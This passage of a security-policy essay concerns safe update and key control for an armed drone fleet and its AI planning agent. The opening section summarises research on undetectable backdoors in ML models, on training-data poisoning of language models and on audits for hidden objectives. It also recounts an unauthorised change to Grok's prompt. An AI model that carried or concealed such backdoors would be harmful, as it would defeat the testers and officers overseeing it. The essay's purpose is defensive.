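An attacker can hide a backdoor from a tester who can only give the model inputs and observe its answers. The attacker adds a digital-signature check to the model. If an input image contains a valid signature, hidden for example in tiny variations of brightness, the model gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. To find a triggering image, the tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. This method works with any model, but an analyst with access to the weights might notice the signature check.

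In the other result, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker must use the prescribed training method and data, and controls only the random numbers used in training. The attacker draws these from a slightly altered distribution that nobody can efficiently distinguish from the honest one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proof covers only a simple family of methods, in which the model computes many random features of its input and learns how much weight to give each. It does not cover the deep neural networks that a drone would normally use to recognise objects.

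These results rule out a universal detector, but not methods that find many backdoors or make them harmless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The user runs the model on several random inputs related to the real one and combines the answers, so that the trigger has no effect. The proof applies only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a linear formula, so it does not cover tasks like telling an ambulance from a tank.

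Experiments with language models are more encouraging, at least when testers have good access to the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that recovers triggers by extracting training examples that a model has memorised. The scanner also needs the model's files, and it works best on triggers that always produce the same response.

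Planting a backdoor may take little effort. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a chosen phrase. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest model tested had more than 20 times as many weights as the smallest. The backdoor was harmless and the models were small by current standards, but the finding suggests that an outsider could plant a backdoor without the vendor's knowledge.

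The armed service's best available protection is to obtain the weights and training data and have a team search them for hidden behaviour, in addition to testing ordinary performance. Even that team could miss a trigger, so the designers should keep the most important limits, such as the boundary around the capital, in ordinary code that reviewers can read and the model cannot override.

### Changes that nobody has to sign

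The behaviour of an AI service that runs on a server can change without a new model. On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. Someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt (its standing instructions) at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, according to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

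The change did not alter the model's weights, so checking the model's signature would not have detected it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier incident in February, when xAI blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. Both explanations come from xAI itself.

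xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor answers at all hours. Publication helps outsiders criticise the official prompt, but does not prove that the server is using it.

The flight-planning agent in the drone fleet has the same weakness. Its server should load a prompt only if the required officers have signed it, and should log the hash of every prompt it uses. The testers should also test the weights and prompt together, because staff who approve a model with one prompt learn little about how it will behave with another. An administrator who could replace the server's software could still disable these checks. Apple addressed that problem in its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, by making each phone require hardware-backed evidence that a server is running software listed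 in a public log. The computers that request flight plans could require the same kind of evidence from the agent's server.

### What American policy requires after a change

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate testing of any change made to an autonomous weapon after it has passed its initial operational tests, to ensure that the change has not degraded critical safety features. The directive applies to armed systems but not to unarmed drones. Testers must look for new operating states, such as a new mode of searching for targets, and test each one. If an update changes how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to repeat operational tests of the whole system.

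Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before entering service. A later version needs new approval if changes in its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what those officials approved. New weights that let an armed drone attack a different class of vehicle would probably need new approval, while a fix for a radio fault probably would not.

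The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on retesting, so even an urgent change to an armed drone should get some testing. The directive does not specify how much testing is "appropriate" or require anyone to tie the results to the hash of the file that the weapons receive.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of War to ask what would reduce the risks if a revision compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appeared to be public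 by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

Compliance with existing guidance is uneven. The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials responsible for ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an armed service may not notice that a change has made a weapon less safe.

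### An urgent security fix

Suppose an enemy is using a flaw in the drones' radio software to make some of them land. The vendor has written a 40-line fix. The normal review takes ten days, and a shortened one takes one day.

The officers have to compare the risks of waiting and of a hasty update. Suppose the shortened review raises the chance of releasing a serious fault from 0.5% to 3%, an increase of 2.5 percentage points. If the enemy has a 2% chance each day of causing equally serious harm through the flaw, nine extra days of review carry a risk of 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, and the officers should choose the shortened review. If nobody else seems to know of the flaw and the daily chance is 0.1%, waiting adds a risk of only about 0.9%, and they should complete the normal review. The two risks are about equal when the daily chance is 0.28%. Officers will not know these numbers precisely,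 but they can ask whether anyone is already using the flaw, which matters most to the decision.

An emergency procedure can save time on checks that depend on people or long trials. It should keep the automated checks that would expose a substituted file, because an attacker might create an emergency to get one signed.

| Check | Normal review | Emergency review | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | Two engineers examine the changed component, 5 days | Two engineers examine the 40 lines and whatever they affect, 4 hours | Complete the normal review |
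| Independent rebuild and hash comparison | Required | Required, 2 hours | Nothing further |
| Simulated flights | Full set, 2 days | Limits, return command and list of control stations, 6 hours | Run the full set |
| Test flights | 3 days | Two spare drones, 2 hours | Complete the programme |
| Entry in the log | Required | Required, marked as an emergency | Outside inspectors review the decision |

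The vendor can request the emergency procedure but should not be able to invoke it alone, since it wrote both the flawed code and the fix. A duty officer from the service and another from the civilian authority should agree in writing on which checks to shorten and why. The quorum stays the same, so all three bodies still have to sign a complete firmware image, and each needs someone on call at night.

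Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that takes a similar approach to a different problem, the slow approval of weapons against enemy drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and to complete the longer paperwork while troops use the equipment. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. The memorandum requires a written explanation for refusals. An emergency signing rule should require one for approvals too, because officers who shorten a check take a greater risk than those who refuse an update.

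The shortened checks then have to be completed in full by a fixed date, such as 14 days after release. The three bodies could enforce this by refusing to sign any routine update until the review is complete. The vendor and the service both want new features, so they would have a reason to finish it. Making the drones reject the emergency update after the deadline would be dangerous, since a late report could ground the fleet or bring back the flaw. People who took no part in the emergency decision should conduct the review, and the civilian authority should count how often the service uses the procedure. If the service handled 20 of the year's 52 updates this way, the normal review would be either too slow or too easy to avoid.

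New model weights are poorly suited to an emergency fix because the officers cannot review only the part that changed. If the enemy had found a way to make the recognition model mistake ambulances for tanks, it would be safer at first to switch off the function that uses the model, or to return to earlier weights that had already passed the full tests. The drones' rollback protection would reject the earlier file under its old version number, so the officers would have to sign it again as a new release. They would also need to confirm that the testers had tried those weights with the drones' current flight software.

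## Checking and installing the update on each unit

An attacker can harm a fleet without forging anything, by sending a drone an old update that the officers signed, withholding a new one, or combining two that don't work together. A drone therefore has to check more than the signatures, often without a link to anyone who could confirm the result.

### The checks and what they stop

Suppose version 41 of the flight software reaches a drone running version 40. Most of the checks below come from Uptane's standard for road vehicles, simplified and put in an order that would suit a drone.

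| Check | What the drone does | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and quorum | Counts valid signatures from different authorised keys, and compares the image's hash with the signed one | Forged or altered software |
| Intended hardware | Compares the model named in the manifest with its own | Genuine software that would disable this model |
| Version number | Rejects anything older than it has already accepted | Rollback |
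| Expiry date | Rejects an out-of-date statement of which version is current | Freezing, in which an attacker replays old statements so that the drone never learns of a new version |
| Consistency | Confirms that the signers approved this combination of components | Mixing of incompatible components |
| Safe state | Waits until it is on the ground, with its motors off and enough battery | A restart in flight |
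| Spare partition | Writes version 41 to a separate part of its storage and leaves version 40 intact | A half-written update after a power failure |
| Trial start | Returns to version 40 if version 41 does not start or keeps crashing | A genuine update that does not work |

The signature check comes first because the later checks rely on information in the signed files.

An attacker can mix old and new versions because a drone updates its components separately. Suppose a new camera program sends colours in a different order, and the vendor has retrained the recognition model to match. Someone who controls the link could deliver the camera program and withhold the retrained model. The new program and the old model would both be genuine, but the drone would recognise objects badly. To prevent this, the signers can approve one list of components for the whole drone, and the drone then installs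 all the changes or none.

An attacker can also interfere with the download. The Update Framework (TUF) limits how many bytes a unit will accept, so an endless file cannot fill its storage. Uptane requires vehicles to monitor download speed, because an attacker might send a fix so slowly that it never arrives. Uptane also requires that any instruction to install nothing name the vehicle it is meant for. Otherwise an attacker could copy the instruction from an up-to-date vehicle and send it to one that needed a fix.

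The trial start catches broken software but not malicious software that starts normally. It also protects only the files it covers, so a bad settings file could still disable a drone that kept a spare copy of its firmware but overwrote its settings.

The code that makes these checks can itself be faulty. Cybersecurity Help, a vulnerability database, lists a fault in the Go version of TUF, which implemented the rollback checks incorrectly for every role except root. An attacker could use this fault to make units install older software. Before accepting the fleet, the armed service should therefore try each attack on a real drone, using an old version, an expired statement and a mismatched pair of components, all with valid signatures.

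### A counter that only moves forward

The version number that a drone stores to block rollback must never decrease, because an attacker who could lower it could reinstall old software. Uptane recommends putting a release counter in the lists from both its repositories, so that an intruder who controls only the director repository cannot make a unit install an old version.

The same rule can block recovery from a bad release. Suppose version 41 makes drones lose height in heavy rain, and nobody notices until 1,000 drones have installed it. Version 40 was safe in rain, but those drones now reject it. The vendor can rebuild the old code as version 42, but the drones stay unsafe in rain until the three bodies check and sign it.

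A drone could instead wait until version 41 had completed ten flights before raising its counter. Until then, it could return to the copy of version 40 in its spare partition. But if version 41 fixed a security hole, an attacker could try to make the new software crash during those ten flights so that the drone went back to the vulnerable version.

A better default is a separate security counter, which the signers raise only when a release closes a serious security hole. The open-source bootloader MCUboot supports this. If versions 40 and 41 both had counter 7, a drone could switch between them. If version 42 closed a serious hole and had counter 8, a drone that installed it could not go back to either. The signers would have to decide which holes were serious, and if they misjudged a serious one as minor, a drone could still be rolled back to a version that had it.

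A separate counter also suits chips that record the count by permanently burning fuses. If a chip had 64 fuses and burned one for every weekly update, it would run out in about 15 months.

Attackers who briefly obtain signing keys can use the version number to block later updates, which The Update Framework (TUF) calls a fast-forward attack. They might sign a list numbered 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, so that every later genuine list looks old. Under TUF, the holders of the root keys respond by replacing the timestamp or snapshot keys. Each unit then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot lists and accepts lower numbers again. A version number recorded by burning fuses cannot be lowered, so a drone should not burn any until the new version has passed its trial.

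### Expiry and the 300 drones out of contact

Day to day, the most important expiry date is the one on the short signed statement of which release is current, called the approval below. A short limit does little harm to a drone that has been out of contact, even for a year in storage, because the drone can download a new approval when it reconnects. If the root keys have changed in the meantime, under TUF the unit downloads each intermediate list of keys in turn and ignores the expiry dates of all but the last.

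A short limit is a problem for drones that people update by hand. Suppose 120 of the 300 are at forward bases under constant jamming, where a courier delivers each update on a USB stick 12 days after the service prepares it. The other 180 will reconnect before anyone updates them.

| | 7-day limit | 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time an attacker can hide a new release by replaying one old approval | 7 days | 90 days |
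| Time an isolated drone could still install a bad release that the signers withdrew on day 3 | 4 more days | 87 more days |
| The 120 drones supplied by courier | Cannot install the update, because its approval has expired | Can install it |
| Time the signing office could be out of action before updates stop, if it renews approvals daily | At least 6 days | At least 89 days |

Neither limit suits the whole fleet. Seven days is reasonable for drones in regular contact. The service could send the image and the approval to the forward bases separately. An image may be many megabytes and has to go by courier, but an approval can be under a kilobyte, so a radio operator could send a new one during a short gap in the jamming.

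If a base has no link, the signers could issue a 90-day approval that covers only that base's drones and only a release the rest of the fleet has flown for two weeks. An attacker could still keep those drones on an old release for up to 90 days, but that release would have already worked elsewhere.

Checking expiry dates also requires a reliable clock. A drone with a flat battery may restart with the wrong date, and an enemy can give it a false one by imitating satellite navigation signals. The drone would then treat old approvals as valid if its date were too early, or every approval as expired if its date were too late. It should take the time from a signed message and never accept a date earlier than the latest one it has verified.

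An expired approval should prevent the drone from installing updates that depend on it, and should trigger a warning when the drone next makes contact. It should not stop the drone from flying, obeying a command to return, downloading a new approval, or going back to its last good version. The drone should also keep its record of version numbers. VMware describes a test of TUF's reference code that confirms the rollback check still uses a timestamp after it has expired. If the drone discarded the expired file, an attacker could wait for the expiry date and then send an older one.

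### Making a targeted update visible

The instructions that Uptane's director signs must identify the computer that should install each image, so a key holder could use such instructions to update only selected units. For example, a ministry might send 12 drones near the parliament an update that makes them obey an extra control station.

Requiring proof that each file is in the transparency log would make this hard to hide, especially if firmware and model weights also had to be identical for every drone of that type. A manifest could then name a hardware model but not an individual drone. The ministry could still hide 12 serial numbers inside the common file, as the intruders did with the ASUS program, but inspectors would have a copy to examine. Settings that differ between drones, such as compass corrections, would go in a small data file with fixed limits.

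An isolated drone cannot check whether other drones have the same log. But it can store the log's most recent final hash and require proof that any newer log still contains all the earlier entries. When the drone returns to base, technicians can compare its copy with theirs. If neither log is a continuation of the other, somebody has given the drone a false one.

Withholding an update requires no signature, so the log cannot show that somebody has withheld one from 12 drones. To detect this, the operator needs reports from the drones, like those that Uptane's vehicles send to the director. Uptane's reports list the installed software, the latest time each component could verify, and any attack it detected. All three bodies should receive the drones' reports, so that no single body can hide that it withheld an update.

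*zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival to Uptane, found that one of these reports from a vehicle with 100 components was 98.6 kilobytes and took Uptane's reference software 15.4 seconds to verify. These figures suggest that the load would be manageable for drones. If size and time grow in proportion to the number of components, a drone with six would send about 6 kilobytes, and one server could check reports from all 1,700 connected drones in about 26 minutes.

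Malicious firmware could send a false report, so inspectors also need to read the storage of some drones directly. If 12 drones had different software, a random sample of 100 would have a 46% chance of including at least one of them.

### The CrowdStrike failure

Checks on signatures, version numbers and expiry dates would not have stopped the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, because the company itself released the faulty file. CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program on its own computers, then sent them to early adopters and finally to everyone else. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty file skipped these stages, as did other data files describing new kinds of attack.

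CrowdStrike's later review, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), explains the fault. One type of data file could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but the program supplied only 20. The files used in testing accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. Four files released in March and April worked for the same reason.

On 19 July a new CrowdStrike file specified a value for the 21st item in a list. The company's automatic checker passed the file because it was written to expect 21 items, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing item, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

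CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Computers that were offline for that whole period were not affected, and the 300 drones out of contact would not have been either. The update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). By the evening of 29 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

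CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these data files in stages. A new file goes to a small group of machines first, and staff watch the results before sending it to a larger group or withdrawing it. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. The company corrected the program and its checker and hired two outside firms to review the code. This account of the causes and remedies comes from CrowdStrike itself.

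### Staged release and local consent

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Machines crashed as soon as Windows produced an event of the relevant type, so even a short first stage would probably have revealed the fault.

Suppose version 41 goes to 20 drones, then to 200 more, and then to the other 1,480 in contact. If it disabled every drone that installed it, the service would lose 20 drones instead of 1,700. Rarer faults take a larger group to find. If a fault affected 1% of drones, the chance of seeing it among the first 20 would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, but among the first 220 it would be 89%. About two of those 220 drones would fail, compared with 17 if all 1,700 had installed the update at once.

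Each stage of the rollout should be measured in flights, not just hours, because a landing fault appears only when drones land. The drones in each stage should come from different bases and production batches, so that a bad update does not disable a whole unit.

Staging also delays fixes. If the first stage took one day and the second took two, the fleet would spend an extra 4,640 drone-days on the old version. In an emergency the service could shorten the stages to an hour or two each, but it should not skip them. An attacker could disguise a targeted update as a first stage and never extend it to the rest of the fleet. Inspectors should therefore be able to verify that the service chose the drones at random, and the service should have to extend or withdraw each release by a fixed date.

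The rule on staged updates has to cover every file that can change a drone's behaviour, including settings, maps and model weights. CrowdStrike had a staged process but exempted the files it sent most urgently. The flight-planning agent's model can also be updated in stages if the server sends the new model 1% of requests at first and staff compare its plans with the old model's.

Local consent means a drone installs nothing until a technician at its base agrees. The technician knows whether the drone is about to fly a rescue mission, which a distant signing office may not. Consent also slows an attacker who has obtained a quorum of keys. If the drones were spread over 40 bases, technicians at all 40 would have to agree before the attacker controlled the whole fleet, which would give somebody time to notice. But the technicians could not examine the update, so their consent is not a check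 on its contents.

Requiring local commanders' consent lets them leave known flaws unfixed or avoid an update that tightens a limit on their drones. They might be allowed to postpone a routine update for 14 days and an emergency fix for one day. After that, the drone would report the delay to all three bodies but would not install the update without consent, because an attacker could otherwise get around the consent requirement by waiting for the deadline.

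### Rules for road vehicles

Carmakers already have legal duties of this kind. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates. In countries that have adopted it, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process and approval for each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and record each one's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether anyone sought official approval, and confirmation that it passed testing. It must keep its approval documents for at least ten years after production ends.

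Before an over-the-air update, the manufacturer must tell the user what will change, and afterwards whether the update succeeded. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the vehicle must not be drivable until the update finishes. According to the software company itemis, a failed update must not leave the vehicle inoperable. UL, a certification company, says the manufacturer must also be able to restore the previous state.

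The regulation also uses identification numbers for the software that affects each official approval, such as the approval for steering. An inspector can use them to check whether a vehicle has the approved software. Amendments binding since 4 June 2026 revise the rules for these numbers (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026).

ISO 24089, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to organise software updates, from a company's general procedures to the release of a particular update. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, calls it the closest applicable standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), a proposed revision of the official guidance on Regulation 156 also refers to the standard, but that guidance is not mandatory.

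Neither document specifies who should hold the signing key. Regulation 156 makes the manufacturer responsible for secure updates, but does not require a quorum or a signature from anyone outside the company. The approval authority assesses the manufacturer's process and any update that affects an official approval, but it does not sign the updates themselves. Users have a right to information about updates but no power to veto them. A carmaker could therefore comply whether it held the only key, gave the key to a supplier, or shared the power to sign with a public body. A certificate of compliance shows that the manufacturer has an approved update process, but a buyer still has to ask who can sign updates.

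## Transferring the keys to a new holder

A new holder of a signing key cannot verify that the old holder kept no copy. Even if the old holder hands over its HSM, destroys its backups in front of witnesses and swears that nothing remains, it may have forgotten a backup, and whoever finds that backup can sign updates for as long as the drones accept the key. Moving a key is also risky. According to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, eMudhra's weak keys came about when staff tried to move sound keys between two makers' HSMs and switched off the first device's government-approved mode to do it.

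Replacing the keys is safer than handing them over. The new holder generates its own keys, and each drone is updated to accept those instead of the old ones. An updated drone will then reject anything signed with a leftover copy of the old keys.

### How a root change works

The Update Framework (TUF) has a procedure for this. Suppose the armed service is taking over from the vendor. Three vendor officers hold the root keys, and any two can sign. The drones have root list number 4. The transfer would go as follows:

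1. The service's five officers generate keys in their own HSMs and give the vendor only the public halves.
2. The two sides write root list number 5, which names the five new root keys, sets a quorum of three, and replaces the keys for every other role.
3. At least two vendor officers and three service officers sign the same file.
4. The service tries the file on spare drones, including one that has been in storage since root list number 3.
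5. Each drone checks that the number is exactly one higher than its own, and that a quorum of the old keys and a quorum of the new ones have signed. It then stores the list and stops counting the vendor's signatures.
6. Inspectors read the stored list back from a sample of drones, and technicians update those that cannot connect.

Signatures made with the old keys prove that the change is authorised, and those made with the new keys prove that the service can use the keys in the list. A typing error therefore cannot leave the fleet trusting keys that nobody holds. The vendor should still destroy its old keys afterwards, but the service doesn't have to rely on the vendor doing so.

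Step 2 replaces the keys for every role because a vendor that kept the targets keys could still approve files. The list doesn't reach every component that checks signatures. If the chip's permanent memory contains the vendor's public key, the boot code will still require the vendor's signature before it starts new firmware, even if the updater has accepted that firmware. Some chips can store several root keys and permanently disable any one of them. A buyer can have the factory put the buyer's public key in a spare slot, which costs little at that stage and may be impossible later. The debug-unlock keys and the component suppliers' keys also need replacing.

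### Who can act while both sets of keys work

Each drone switches to the new list in a moment, but the whole fleet takes much longer. The 1,700 drones in contact might all have the new list within a day, while the other 300 would still accept updates signed by the vendor. If a quarter of the drones still on the old list reconnected each month, about 53 would remain on it after six months, and the expected number would fall below one after 20 months.

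During that time, two vendor officers, or a thief with two of their keys, could sign a different root list number 5. A drone that accepted the rival list would then reject the genuine one, because it would accept only a number 6 signed with the rival's keys. Technicians would have to recover the drone by hand. The service can shorten the period of danger by updating stored drones over a cable before connecting them to a network.

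The two sides could instead require both holders to sign every update for a few months, so that neither could act alone on any drone that had the interim list. But the vendor could then veto the final step. To prevent this, the vendor should sign the interim and final lists on the same day, and the service should keep the final list until it is needed.

### The DNSSEC root key

ICANN has replaced the DNSSEC root key twice, on 11 October 2018 and 11 October 2026. It held both the old and the new key each time, so control did not pass to a new holder. But each replacement tested whether a very large number of resolvers, the machines that look up internet addresses for users, could adopt a new trust anchor.

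ICANN published the latest DNS root key, signed with the old one, on 11 January 2025. A resolver that updates itself must observe a new key for 30 days before trusting it. Hackaday (2026) points out that an attacker who published a false key would have to keep control of the system for over a month before resolvers accepted it. Resolvers could trust the real key from 10 February 2025, according to ICANN's slides for DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators. The old key stopped signing on 11 October 2026, and ICANN plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027. Resolvers will therefore have trusted both keys for 23 months, during which a thief who stole either key could have used it. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the deletion of the old private key for 29 April 2027.

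The 2026 change went well. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement of 15 October that the change was complete and that ICANN was assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no large outages, but it cites an administrator who reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu, a type of Linux, could no longer look up signed domains, which stopped email. A user also reported that his ASUS router's firmware contained only the old key.

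Before the change, ICANN said that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the new key. That figure excludes resolvers that do not report, which are probably more likely to be neglected. Some resolvers get new anchors only through a software update or from an administrator, and ICANN (2026) had warned operators of older or manually configured systems to check theirs. A fleet's operator, unlike ICANN, has a list of every drone and can count the ones that have not reported.

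Both changes were late. ICANN postponed the first from 2017 to 2018 because of "noisy metrics", according to its slides for NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group. It planned the second for 2021, but the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling. ICANN then abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the HSMs were reaching the end of their life. Nobody was trying to obstruct either change, yet the second slipped by five years. An armed service whose contract with its vendor ends on a fixed date should start the root change at least a year before that date.

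A 30-day wait would also suit a planned transfer of the drone fleet, because it would give all three bodies time to notice a root change they had not approved. But it would leave the old holder in control for another month, and it would be far too slow after a theft, which the next section covers.

### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's change was harder because other companies made the machines. In a PC's secure-boot system, the manufacturer's platform key authorises a second key, which signs changes to the lists of permitted and forbidden boot software. Microsoft's certificates dated from 2011 and had begun to expire. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) lists expiry dates of 24 June 2026 for the second key's certificate, and 27 June and 19 October for two used to verify boot software. Microsoft had been distributing replacements since 2024.

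Some PCs missed the June deadline. Microsoft does not appear to have published a count. Windows Latest refers to "a meaningful number" of devices, while TweakTown's *Microsoft is refreshing Secure Boot certificates* quotes the company as saying beforehand that a "fraction of devices" would need help from a third party. There were several reasons:

- Some PCs needed new firmware from their maker before they could accept the certificates, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains. The platform key also belongs to the maker, so Microsoft could not authorise a new second key alone.
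- Versions of Windows that no longer receive updates did not get the certificates, unless the owner had joined Microsoft's extended-support programme.
- Organisations that manage their own updates, particularly for servers and specialised devices, had to plan the change themselves.

A PC that missed the change still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates. But until it gets the new certificates, it cannot receive additions to the list of forbidden boot software, because Microsoft could no longer sign these with the old key after 24 June. If somebody finds a flaw in a validly signed boot program, an attacker can therefore keep using that program against the PC. Microsoft said in July that it would keep sending the new certificates for months.

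This failure is tolerable because the machine keeps working and can catch up later. The expiry of Windows Update's own certificates in May and June 2027 could have worse effects. Huculak (2026), in *Windows Update could stop working on some PCs in 2027*, reports that PCs with outdated versions of Windows could lose access to updates. Those PCs could not then get the fix through Windows Update. The service should keep every past root list so that its drones can still update after being out of contact.

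### When the outgoing holder refuses

A root change needs the old holder's signatures, so the old holder can block it. A court can order a company to sign, but that takes time and may not work against a foreign company or one with no staff left. The service needs a way to change the root without the old holder's cooperation, and it has to arrange this while the vendor still wants the contract.

The cheapest arrangement is for the vendor to sign the next root list in advance. On the day the vendor and the service agree the contract, the service generates its keys, the vendor signs root list number 5 naming them, and a trusted party stores the file. If the vendor later refuses to cooperate, the service adds its own signatures and sends the list to the drones. Anyone who stole the file could use it only to give the service control of its own fleet. The list may have expired by the time the service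 needs it, but the service can immediately follow it with a new number 6, since only the latest list's expiry date matters.

The arrangement fails if the vendor issues a different root list numbered 5 in the meantime, because the drones would then ignore the stored one. The contract should forbid any root change until the vendor has signed and deposited a replacement for the stored list. All three bodies should watch the transparency log for new root lists, because a vendor planning to refuse the transfer might issue one first.

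Without such a file, technicians have to replace the trust anchor on each drone. At 15 minutes a drone and $100 an hour, this would cost $50,000, provided the service has the debug-unlock keys and the chip permits the change. If the chip doesn't permit it, the service must replace the flight computers, which would cost $2 million at $1,000 each. A vendor that knew this could ask nearly $2 million for two signatures. The service would do well to secure the debug-unlock keys and a replaceable anchor in the original contract, even if it never expects to use them.

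### Six occasions for a transfer

| Occasion | Who must consent | If the outgoing holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| End of contract | The vendor and the new holder | The service uses the list signed in advance and withholds the final payment |
| Vendor insolvency | The official who controls the vendor's assets, and often a court | The service uses the stored list or replaces the anchors by hand |
| Sale to another state | Seller, buyer, and any government with a right to approve resale | The buyer should not accept delivery |
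| Dismissal of a custodian | A quorum of the other custodians | The refusal has no effect if the others can form a quorum |
| Change of government | The custodians, once a court or legislature has confirmed the result | The other bodies replace the officers who refuse, if the quorum allows it |
| Imminent capture of a signing site | Nobody beyond the officers there, under standing orders | Officers at other sites remove the site's keys |

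A contract's final payment is useful leverage only if the service checks the drones before paying. The service might release half of it when the 1,700 drones in contact report the new root list, and the rest when inspectors have checked a sample of drones and found no trace of the vendor's keys.

**Insolvency.** The American electric carmaker Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. It agreed to sell about 3,200 unsold cars for up to $46.25 million to American Lease, a New York company that rents cars to ride-hailing drivers. The cars depended on Fisker's servers for remote functions and software updates. In October, after American Lease had paid most of the price, Fisker told it that moving the cars' data to a server outside Fisker's control was technically impossible. American Lease objected in court. The two companies settled within weeks, and American Lease agreed to pay up to about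 $2.5 million more for support and access to the technology. Existing Fisker owners formed an association to keep their cars running.

The dispute was about servers and data, but a drone fleet's owner could easily face the same problem with signing keys. American Lease could have avoided much of the trouble by moving one car to its own server before paying for the rest. If a vendor becomes insolvent, the official in charge has to raise money for creditors and may try to sell the keys. A hostile company that bought them would also gain control of the fleet. A contract can require the vendor to make the root change as soon as its finances fall below a stated level, while it still has engineers and before a court controls what it may do.

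Suppose the armed service sells 400 of its drones to another state and keeps 1,600. If it handed over its signing keys, the buyer could also sign updates for the 1,600. An ordinary root change is risky too, because a root list identifies keys but not individual drones, so the file that transferred the 400 would also transfer any other drone that received it. Technicians should instead replace the anchors over a cable before delivery, while the drones are in one place, which leaves no signed file for anyone to misuse. The buyer should reinstall the boot code and read back every anchor on every drone, because the seller has a motive to keep its access.

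When one government transfers a system to another, the vendor's government may also have to agree. Denmark and the Netherlands needed American approval before they could give Ukraine their F-16 fighters. The vendor's government could approve the transfer on the condition that the vendor keeps a key, so the buyer should find out whether it will before negotiating a price.

**Replacing a custodian.** ICANN replaces individuals without changing the root key. IANA's list of ceremonies records new crypto officers in 2023, 2024 and 2025. ICANN can do this because these officers never have the key itself. However, a former holder of a share of the backup key could have copied it. When ICANN replaced two of its seven share holders in April 2024, it reissued the cards. If it always passed on the same shares, five former holders could eventually combine their copies to reconstruct the backup key.

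Where each custodian has a separate key, the remaining custodians sign a new root list that leaves out the dismissed officer's key and adds a successor's. They should do this soon, though it isn't an emergency. With a quorum of three out of five and the 5% risk per officer assumed earlier, having one officer who is certain to be hostile raises the chance that an attacker could sign from 0.12% to 1.4%, because the attacker then needs only two of the other four.

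**Change of government.** In a normal change of government, the keys do not need to move. The officers hold their posts as public servants, and a new minister can replace them one at a time. Problems arise when a defeated leader refuses to leave, or uses the last weeks in office to appoint loyal custodians. The bodies could agree to make no root change between an election and the handover unless a court or the legislature approves it. A complete ban would be dangerous because a key stolen during those weeks could not be replaced until the handover.

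If both sides claim to have won the election, the custodians should keep the existing arrangement until the court or legislature decides. The drones can fly on their current software in the meantime. Keeping the arrangement favours the incumbent, who appointed the present officers, so it is fair only if those officers can't form a quorum by themselves.

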